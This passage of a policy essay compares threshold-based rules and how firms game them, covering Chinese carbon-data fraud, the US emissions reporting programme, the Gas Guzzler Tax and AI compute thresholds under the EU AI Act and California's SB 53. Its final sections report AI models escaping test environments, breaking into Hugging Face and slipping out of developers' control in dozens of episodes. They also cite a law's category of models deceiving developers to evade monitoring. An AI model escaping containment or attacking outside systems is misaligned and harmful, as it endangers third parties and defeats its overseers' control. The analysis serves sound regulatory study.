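
Fines for cheating were also small. Until May 2024, the fine for falsifying data was 10,000 to 30,000 yuan, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Releases Carbon Allowance Trading Regulations* (2024). Allowances sold for an average of about 66 yuan in 2022 and 2023, based on the ministry's trading figures. At that price, a company could recover the largest fine by hiding about 460 tonnes of emissions, or 0.02% of what the average company in the market emits in a year. Regulators could also reduce the company's free allowances, but they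 were not required to.

The penalties are now much heavier. A company that fabricates data loses its illegal earnings, pays a fine of five to ten times that amount and forfeits at least half of its free allowances for the next period. A technical firm can permanently lose its licence, and it can no longer work for both companies and regulators in the same province. Since 2023, its staff can also face criminal charges for falsifying emissions data.

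Even a fine of five times the earnings from cheating makes it unprofitable on average only if regulators catch at least one cheat in six, leaving aside the lost allowances.

Fraud should be easier to detect now that companies file data and supporting documents every month, and city, provincial and national authorities review them. In 2024, technical reviewers in Chongqing found 286 problems in the filings of 32 power companies and sent filings back 203 times, according to a notice from Chongqing's environment bureau (重庆市生态环境局). Most problems were missing documents or documents that did not support the reported figures. Such checks make careless fraud harder, but a well-forged coal test could still pass.

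The ministry says data quality has improved in all areas. As evidence of good verification, it cites 16,611 official evaluations, 99.7% of which rated the verifiers' work as satisfactory. But the evaluations were done by provincial authorities, who also had a reason to want the market to look sound. Unannounced repeat tests of coal, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, would be more convincing.

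### Is it enough to expose the gaming?

In each of these cases, someone discovered the gaming by comparing the official number with another source. But exposure did not stop carmakers, who kept using the official figures to meet their limits even as drivers' fuel records showed, for years, a growing gap between those figures and actual fuel use. Independent data helps most when regulators act on it, as they did in Gujarat by basing auditors' pay on the repeat measurements.

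Regulators can respond by demanding a bigger reported cut or by making gaming harder, which raises *β* in the model. When the firm's target is 40 tonnes and *β* is 0.5, raising the target by 10 tonnes brings only 2 more tonnes of abatement. Keeping the target at 40 and raising *β* to 6 brings 22 more. If *β* is already 6, raising the target by 10 tonnes brings 7.5 more.

Regulators tightened the EU ETS too late to explain its early success. The strongest evidence that it cut emissions covers the years up to 2012, well before the reserve began to remove surplus allowances. Later tightening could have contributed to those cuts only if companies expected it. The power to tighten a rule plausibly keeps it working, but the carbon record doesn't prove this.

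Rules on weapons and computing give some idea of the harm that delay in updating a rule can do. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that in 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then used a missile system that would enter an orbital path but strike before completing a full circuit, so it stayed within the treaty. The two countries did not agree to ban such missiles until 1979. By contrast, when the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on AI chip exports in October 2023, it waived the usual 30-day wait, and the new rule took effect in less than a week.

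However, updating a metric quickly helps only while the quantity it measures still matters. Frequent changes could not keep the US limits on supercomputer exports effective once buyers could link cheaper machines together.

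## What happens when a pollution rule applies only above a size threshold?

When a rule applies only above a size threshold, a lower number helps a company only if it falls below that threshold. Carmakers have made tiny changes to cars to get onto the right side of such thresholds. There is less evidence on carbon thresholds, but US power companies may have cleaned up the larger plants that had to report their emissions while letting small, exempt plants get dirtier.

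### Where are the lines?

The EU ETS covers a site that burns fuel if its boilers, turbines and furnaces can together burn enough to release more than 20 megawatts of heat. This threshold is based on capacity rather than emissions, though some industries have thresholds based on output instead. A gas boiler just above the 20-megawatt threshold would emit roughly 35,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide if it ran at full power all year. A backup boiler of the same size that ran a tenth of the time would emit only about 3,500 tonnes, but the scheme would still cover it.

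The scheme covers roughly 40% of the EU's emissions, from around 10,000 sites, a small minority of the places that burn fuel. The European Commission has put the number of combustion plants between 1 and 50 megawatts at about 143,000.

The United States has no national carbon market, but since 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Its most common threshold is 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, which *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) equates to the emissions from the energy use of about 2,200 homes. A site above the threshold must report its emissions every year, and the EPA publishes them, but the program doesn't require any site to emit less.

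*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) says that about 8,000 sites report their emissions, and that together they produce about half of the US total. (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility.) About 1,000 suppliers, such as fuel companies, also report the emissions that their products will cause, which raises the share covered to between 85% and 90%. The programme can therefore count emissions from the petrol burned in millions of cars without requiring drivers to report.

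The share of sites that report depends on the industry. In Yang and colleagues' data on coal, oil and gas power plants, 56% of the yearly records came from plants in the programme.

### How can researchers tell whether companies are avoiding a line?

They look for bunching, an unusual cluster of companies or products just on the favourable side. Suppose a rule applies to plants that emit 25,000 tonnes or more, and researchers sort plants into bands 1,000 tonnes wide:

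| Emissions (thousand tonnes) | Plants expected | Plants found |
|---|---|---|
| 22–23 | 42 | 42 |
| 23–24 | 41 | 41 |
| 24–25 | 40 | 60 |
| 25–26 | 39 | 19 |
| 26–27 | 38 | 38 |
| 27–28 | 37 | 37 |

The researchers estimate how many plants to expect in the two size bands beside the threshold by fitting a smooth curve to the bands farther away. Here they find 20 more plants than expected just below the threshold and 20 fewer just above it, so about 20 plants probably moved from above it to below.

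The count does not show whether those plants burned less fuel or only reported less. It also misses companies that avoid the rule by keeping each plant well below the threshold, for example by building two 15,000-tonne plants instead of one 30,000-tonne plant.

### Cars designed to fit a tax bracket

The clearest evidence of bunching in environmental policy comes from the Gas Guzzler Tax, which the United States charges on cars that use a lot of fuel. The tax rises in steps. Since 1991, it has been $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4, which burns about six more gallons over 12,000 miles.

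*Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) examined 1,221 taxed models from 1991 to 2009. Every step in the tax falls at a rating ending in .5, so carmakers had a reason to avoid ratings ending in .4. There were 150 models with ratings ending in .5 and only 99 with ratings ending in .4. Without manipulation, there should have been about 125 of each, and an excess this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Allowing for the overall shape of the distribution hardly changed the result.

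The tax does not apply to pickups, vans and sport-utility vehicles, or to cars that use less fuel. Carmakers had no reason to create the same pattern in these vehicles, and neither group showed any bunching at .5. Among taxed cars, models that sold well were more likely to be on the lower-tax side of a step, as one would expect if adjusting a model has a fixed cost that the carmaker can spread over its sales. The main exceptions were very expensive sports and luxury cars, whose buyers may not care about a few hundred dollars.

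Carmakers could make these adjustments late in a car's development, after early tests had shown how close it was to a step. They could reprogram the engine or fit lighter parts, different tyres, or panels that smoothed the airflow under the car. Some cars with manual gearboxes force the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Many people believe carmakers install this feature to reduce the tax, and companies sell kits that they say disable it.

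Most of these changes would save a little fuel on the road too, so they are not pure gaming. But carmakers put their effort into models near a step, where a tiny improvement brought a large reward, and had less reason to improve the others. Sallee and Slemrod calculate that these small adjustments did more economic harm than good.

Rules that treat categories differently can have stranger effects. Sallee and Slemrod repeat the story that when Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, manufacturers built a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats.

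### Do plants stay below the carbon lines?

Cement companies in the EU ETS have responded to an output threshold for free allowances, which is separate from the threshold that decides which plants the scheme covers. From 2013, a plant whose output had fallen below half its historical level received only half its free allowances. A plant entitled to 400,000 allowances would keep them all at 51% of its old output but lose 200,000 at 49%. Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2014), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, studied 246 plants that make clinker, the main ingredient of cement, and found that when demand was low, companies adjusted their output to get more free allowances.

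The EU introduced this threshold to stop giving spare allowances to plants that were barely running. For a plant just below the threshold, the cheapest response could be to make extra clinker and so emit more.

There is much less evidence on whether companies choose boilers just under 20 megawatts to stay out of the scheme. The EU adds up the capacity of the boilers on each site, so a company can't escape by replacing one big boiler with two medium ones, although the total excludes units below 3 megawatts. The French finding that the scheme changed emissions at companies outside it by less than 1% suggests that little production moved below the threshold, but it doesn't show whether any company bought a smaller boiler.

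A US plant can in principle get its emissions under 25,000 tonnes by running less, but a brief dip isn't enough to leave the reporting programme. The plant can stop reporting only after its emissions have stayed below 25,000 tonnes for five years in a row, or below 15,000 for three. If they later rise back to 25,000, it must resume reporting.

Tomar found that sites which eventually left the programme had cut their emissions by about 33%, while those of sites that joined late had grown by about 10%. This is weak evidence of avoidance. Some sites that left may have wanted to escape the programme, but factories shrinking or expanding for ordinary business reasons would produce the same pattern.

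Yang and colleagues argue that, before the programme began, power companies could not have manipulated which plants it would cover, because the EPA first proposed the threshold in April 2009. That date rules out manipulation before the proposal, but a plant's initial status depended on its 2010 emissions, so owners had more than eight months' notice before that year began.

### Does a duty to report change behaviour?

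It probably does, even when the rule sets no limit. Companies evidently disliked the US programme. Before the programme began, the EPA received 766 letters about its rules for burning fuel, mostly from manufacturers who thought the requirements excessive.

Tomar compared industrial sites in the United States with similar sites in Canada, where large emitters had been publishing their emissions since 2004. Sites in both countries faced similar swings in demand and energy prices. US sites began measuring their emissions in 2010, but the EPA did not publish the first figures until January 2012. Emissions from the two groups of sites moved together until then, after which US emissions fell by 7.9% relative to Canadian emissions.

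This is a difference-in-differences estimate, like those for the EU ETS. It controls for separate shocks to each industry in each year and for the price of natural gas, which fracking had lowered in the United States. The cuts were concentrated in industries that can't easily move abroad, such as cement, so offshoring does not explain them. Most of the cuts came within two years, but some improvements can be made quickly. At one army arsenal in New York State, engineers fitted new controls and sensors to a boiler in three days and cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 4%.

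Tomar attributes the fall partly to benchmarking, in which managers compare their own site with their rivals' reports. Sites that had looked dirtier than their rivals in the published data made larger cuts, and the gaps between sites in the same industry narrowed. Cuts were also larger in states whose senators favoured action on climate change, which suggests that companies feared future laws.

Measuring emissions and reporting them privately to the EPA had no significant effect on how much sites emitted in the two years before the data became public. That matters for AI rules under which companies report only to a regulator. This result is less certain than the main one, because nobody had measured most of these sites' emissions before 2010, so Tomar had to estimate them.

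The companies could have cut their reported emissions without cutting their real ones, because sites certify their own reports and no outside auditor has to check them. The EPA runs electronic checks and could fine a company up to $37,500 a day for falsifying a report, but by the time of Tomar's study it had never taken enforcement action under the programme. The US companies' investment did rise relative to that of the Canadian ones, which suggests that at least some of the cuts were real.

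Yang and colleagues studied power plants, which Tomar had left out. Power plants of every size already reported to the US Department of Energy, so the researchers could see what happened both above and below the threshold. The programme mainly made existing figures easier to find. After it began, plants in the programme cut their emissions per megawatt-hour by about 7% compared with plants outside it.

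When the researchers calculated emissions from fuel records instead of the plants' own emissions figures, the cut was about 4%. Some of the 7% cut may therefore have existed only in the reports, although the fuel records also cover different years.

They then looked at companies that owned both reporting and non-reporting plants. Emissions per megawatt-hour at these companies' non-reporting plants rose by 25% to 56% compared with plants owned by companies outside the programme. They found no significant change across each company as a whole, and concluded that companies had shifted emissions to places where the public was less likely to notice.

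| | Tomar | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Industrial sites other than power plants | Coal, oil and gas power plants |
| Compared with | Similar sites in Canada | US power plants outside the programme |
| Years | 2010–2013 | 2004–2018 |
| What they measured | Tonnes emitted | Emissions per megawatt-hour |
| Change at reporting sites | −7.9% | −7% |
| Change at the same companies' non-reporting sites | No data | +25% to +56% |
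| Change across the whole company | No data | Not significant |

The two studies agree about the sites that reported. They could conflict only over whether total emissions fell, and Tomar's data can't show whether they did, because the programme collected nothing from US sites below the reporting threshold. If an industrial company had moved work from a reporting factory to a small one nearby, the study would have recorded a cut.

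The evidence that power companies cancelled out their own cuts is weaker than it first appears. If all of a company's plants start with the same emissions per megawatt-hour, a 7% improvement at its reporting plants and a 56% increase at its other plants cancel out only if the other plants generate about 11% of its electricity. If the increase is 25%, that share rises to about 22%. Non-reporting plants are mostly small, and half the plant records in the study show less than 41,000 megawatt-hours a year, against an average of 1.3 million. Non-reporting plants therefore probably generated well below 11% of most companies' electricity.

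The comparison group was also tiny. About 93% of the company records came from companies with at least one reporting plant, leaving around 50 yearly records, or roughly six companies a year, from companies with none. When the analysis allows for permanent differences between companies, the 95% confidence interval for the company-wide estimate runs from a cut of about 7% to a rise of about 24%. The data are therefore compatible with companies having cancelled out the improvement, and barely compatible with their having kept all of it.

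Cheap gas also makes the programme's effect harder to isolate. Coal and oil plants in the programme were more likely to switch fuels than those outside it, and Yang and colleagues ask why cheap gas would lead a plant just above an arbitrary line to switch more readily than one just below. It is a good question, but their main comparison uses plants of all sizes, and large coal plants may have had more to gain from switching. Some power plants also had to report regardless of their emissions because they belonged to an older acid rain programme, so the study is not a clean test of the 25,000-tonne threshold.

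Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues looked at whole companies and found that those in the programme improved their carbon intensity, meaning emissions relative to the size of the business, more than other companies did. Their total emissions did not improve significantly more. Taken together, the studies suggest that reporting sites likely did cut emissions, but that increases elsewhere offset some of the cut. The size of that offset is still unclear.

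### Will the US programme survive?

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the programme's 47 categories of emitters and suppliers, all except oil and gas. Within that category, local gas distributors would stop reporting permanently and the rest of the industry would stop until 2034 (EPA, 2025). Congress had already postponed a charge on the industry's methane emissions until then. EPA (2026) argues that the programme has "no material impact" on the agency's core work.

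If the EPA adopts the proposal as written, nobody will have to submit data for 2025. In February, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for those reports from 31 March to 30 October 2026 and left the rest of the proposal for later. The agency said it would finish work on the rest by October (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*), but in late July it was still only a proposal.

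Some companies that have to report want to keep the programme. Santarsiero (2026) reports in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* that the oil and gas industry tried to weaken the rules on methane but save the federal reporting system, which it relies on.

Without the programme, the EPA would lose data it has used to compile the national emissions inventory. Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* that it would also become harder to identify the companies and states most responsible for US emissions. The loss would be smaller for power plants, which had other reporting duties before the programme began. Most other industrial sites had never published their emissions anywhere else.

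New York is the fourth state with its own greenhouse gas reporting programme, after California, Washington and Oregon, according to Sidley's *New York is Latest State to Finalize Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rules*. Its rule applies from 2026 to sites that emit at least 10,000 tonnes a year, a much lower threshold than the federal one, and the first reports are due in June 2027. If publicity caused the cuts that Tomar found, some may reverse once the federal reports stop, and most other states would have little public data to show it.

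## How do AI compute thresholds work, and what have they caught and missed?

AI compute thresholds work much like the EPA's 25,000-tonne reporting line. A developer that crosses one has to assess and report its models' risks. So far, a handful of large companies have become legally required to publish and follow safety plans as a result. But some of the most capable models of 2026 used too little training compute to count under California's law, and a widely reported hacking incident fell outside the same law because of how it defines an incident. There is no public evidence that any developer deliberately stayed below a threshold.

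### How do you estimate training compute?

A language model contains a large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb gives the training compute, in FLOP, as:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more per parameter. The rule is approximate because it ignores some smaller calculations.

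Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but only 38% of California's threshold of 10²⁶. Meta would have had to train the same model on more than 41 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

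Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the compute estimate. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model well above the threshold.

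A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware, much as a power station calculates emissions from its fuel. If it runs 16,000 chips for 70 days and each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total is about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can read these numbers from its own logs, but outsiders have to guess most of them. If an outside estimate of 7 × 10²⁵ is off by a factor of two, the true figure could be 3.5 × 10²⁵ or 1.4 × 10²⁶, and only the second is above California's line.

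### What is hard to count?

The rule of thumb works best for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Mistakes about the other stages mattered little at the time, but those stages have since grown.

One of them is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards good answers. The model may write many attempts and learn from only some of them, so a count based on the tokens it learned from leaves out much of the compute. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model greatly with relatively little compute. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as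 much compute as pre-training. By the rule of thumb, that would have raised the total from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still far below either threshold.

Reinforcement learning often relies on a separate reward model that scores the main model's answers. Developers may have to generate millions of responses to train a reward model, and Epoch AI says existing rules don't count this compute.

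Synthetic data, which is training text written by another AI model, raises a similar problem. Microsoft trained its phi-4 model partly on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the 2023 US order did not.

The largest gap comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed about 3% of the compute. Developers usually distil models because small ones are faster and cheaper to run. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly by having them imitate a much larger one.

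Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spends 3 × 10²⁵ generating synthetic data with it, and then trains a student. The student's own pre-training takes 6 × 10²⁵ and its reinforcement learning 2 × 10²⁵. The student's official size depends on what the rule includes:

| What the rule counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own pre-training and reinforcement learning | 8 × 10²⁵ | No |
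| The same, plus synthetic data | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| The same, plus the teacher's training | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". Its definition doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, so this student model would probably fall below the threshold.

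The definition is stricter about companies that modify an existing model. If a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model that was trained with 8 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the result appears to count as a frontier model, the law's term for a model above the threshold. But a company that downloads someone else's model may not know how much compute was used to train it.

### What does each line trigger?

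The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because a great many businesses use it.

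A developer whose model has this status must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mostly to document how they built their models. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can impose fines.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions to follow in 2027, according to National Law Review. It covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or who has started training one and intends to use that many. These developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model. A smaller company's report need only cover basic matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The company must also report serious incidents to the state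 within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, these companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

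SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It doesn't set a safety standard for the model itself, so a large company could comply with a poor framework as long as it described the framework honestly and followed it.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended to resemble SB 53, is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and, unlike most comparable rules, does not protect whistleblowers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

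All three states acted after President Trump revoked the federal order in January 2025. That order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report how they secured models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and what safety tests had found. It set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, because a small model might help someone design a pathogen.

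| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Second criterion | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission can exempt models above the line or designate models below it | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | 10²⁶ | None | Publish a basic report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents | In force |
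| California SB 53, large frontier developers | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Due to start in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | None | Report training, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

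California may soon go further. In November 2026 it published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that recommends mandatory standards and independent testing. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations with legislators from January. The recommendations are not yet law, nor are several federal bills on advanced AI.

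### What have the laws produced so far?

The most visible result is a set of published safety frameworks. Anthropic, for example, released one for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. In Europe, most large Western developers have signed a code of practice on how to meet the AI Act's duties, but Meta refused.

These documents are weak evidence that the laws changed anything. According to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, so many would probably have published something anyway. Crediting the law for every framework would be like giving carbon credits to a wind farm that would have been built without them. SB 53 added a legal obligation to keep the promises in the frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. For the smallest company subject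 to the heavier duties, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, invoked that obligation when it said OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments the company had promised, including one for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is a critic's allegation, not a court finding. The Midas Project could make it only because OpenAI's promises were public and anyone could check whether the assessments had appeared.

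Outsiders can't check the incident reports in the same way. Developers send them confidentially to the governor's emergency office, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The office posts instructions for developers on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Starting in 2027, it must publish anonymous, aggregated information about the reports each year. Until then, the public can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any.

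The summaries of internal risks are confidential too. This may be justified, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help an attacker. But Tomar found that US factories cut their emissions only after the EPA published their figures. If AI companies behave the same way, the public parts of SB 53 will do more to change their conduct than the confidential ones.

It may be too early to expect much more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, presents SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. On this view, companies are trusted to manage their own risks and disclose how they do it, while the government gains the power to verify what they say. The study adds that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

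### Which frontier models fell below the line?

The thresholds were meant to identify the most advanced models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, including recent models from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other leading developers to cross that threshold soon.

A year later, many leading models were still below the threshold. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some at the frontier. McCandlish is well placed to know, because Anthropic has its own training records while outsiders have only estimates. Developers have learned to train more capable models with the same amount of compute, so a model trained at the threshold is now more capable than it would have been in 2023.

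SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. If most of its models were below the line, some were presumably above it, and one is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But many of the law's duties apply only to the models above the line. If a large company has one model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and four trained with 6 × 10²⁵, its safety framework has to cover only the first, and it can release the other four without publishing a summary of their risks. If the company lost control of one of those four and somebody was injured as a result, SB 53 would "encourage" the company to report the incident but would not require it to.

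A company can still apply its framework to every model, and Anthropic has long published safety reports on new models without any legal duty to do so. The miss is still serious because SB 53's stated aim is to alert the public to risks from "the very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Lawmakers expected that smaller or less advanced developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law, but the models McCandlish described were at the frontier and came from one of the largest developers in the world.

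The gap results partly from a late change to the bill. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators narrowed the bill in response to opponents. They excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.

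The EU's threshold is lower than California's, so it covers more models. For example, a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is well under California's threshold but at six times the EU's. But DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is under both.

The Carnegie Endowment also uses DeepSeek to show that models below California's compute threshold carry risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack (trick into following an attacker's instructions) and jailbreak (get to ignore their safety rules) than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests Carnegie cites measured how easily people could misuse the models. They show that a model below the threshold can have poor safeguards, but not that it could cause a catastrophe, because that also depends on what the model is able to do. The DeepSeek models are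 therefore weaker evidence than the frontier Claude models that the threshold misses dangerous systems.

### Why did SB 53 not cover the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

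It would be natural to blame the compute line, but the law's definition of an incident explains the result by itself. SB 53 requires a developer to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
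4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during a test designed to produce such behaviour.

Losing control of a model therefore counts only if someone is hurt. No injuries or catastrophic damage were reported at Hugging Face, so the first three kinds did not apply.

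The fourth is easier to argue for, because it requires no injury and the models did get around OpenAI's restrictions. But a model can escape from a test without deceiving the people who run it. OpenAI could also say that the evaluation, which tested the models' hacking abilities, was designed to produce this sort of behaviour, though critics could reply that it was not designed to produce an attack on another company. Somebody would also have to show that the episode had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The state's reading is defensible, but the wording leaves room for disagreement over the sort of event that a regulator would want to hear about early.

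SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models, so the compute behind the models is a separate condition. It would have mattered only if the incident had otherwise qualified. Even if California had set its compute threshold at 10²⁵, or had no threshold, the same definition would have excluded a break-in that injured nobody.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53. SB 1047 used the same 10²⁶ threshold, along with a training cost of more than $100 million, but it defined safety incidents more broadly. Its definition included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that July's events fell outside that definition. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

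The state's proposed remedy also concerns the definition. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* recommends expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The report also recommends baseline standards for all AI companies. These would make the compute threshold less important, but would not by themselves have made the July incident reportable.

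OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, also asked for changes. In August it said the law should require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). An expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for compliance. The request is still some evidence that a developer can do this kind of monitoring.

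California was able to act against OpenAI without SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company in September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without enough safeguards. The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026) and accuses it of stonewalling state investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

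California's lawsuit against OpenAI also alleges violations of the state's unfair competition law and seeks $2,500 for each one, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). Neither public nuisance nor unfair competition depends on how much compute a model used. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. No court has ruled yet.

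The investigation suggests that a better definition might bring in many more reports. The state says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 episodes in which it lost control of AI agents during tests, of which only 27 were public when Bonta sued. Many may have been minor, and they were not necessarily attacks on anyone else's systems. The state learned the larger number through an investigation that followed a public scandal, but a reporting law might have revealed it sooner.

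### Was any of this gaming?

The July incident would not have been reportable under a different compute figure, so it was not a case of gaming that figure. Gaming is more plausible among the frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could deliberately stop training just below the threshold, or move work into stages that the law does not count, such as generating synthetic data or training a teacher model.

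No regulator, court or published study has shown that a developer did either. Developers could have built the same models to save money. Compute is expensive, so a developer that can train an equally good model with half as much will do so whether or not a law exists. DeepSeek had a further reason to use less compute, because US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Researchers were also using distillation before the laws existed. They published DistilBERT in 2019, four years before the US order set the first of these thresholds, and developers still use the method because small models cost less to run.

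Developers also have a weaker incentive to game the compute threshold than carmakers had with the CO2 test. A company that already has one model above 10²⁶ FLOP has to publish a safety framework anyway. Keeping its next model below the threshold would mainly spare it from having to publish a summary of risk assessments, which many developers do voluntarily. The incentive is probably stronger for a large company about to cross the threshold for the first time, since it would take on all the duties at once.

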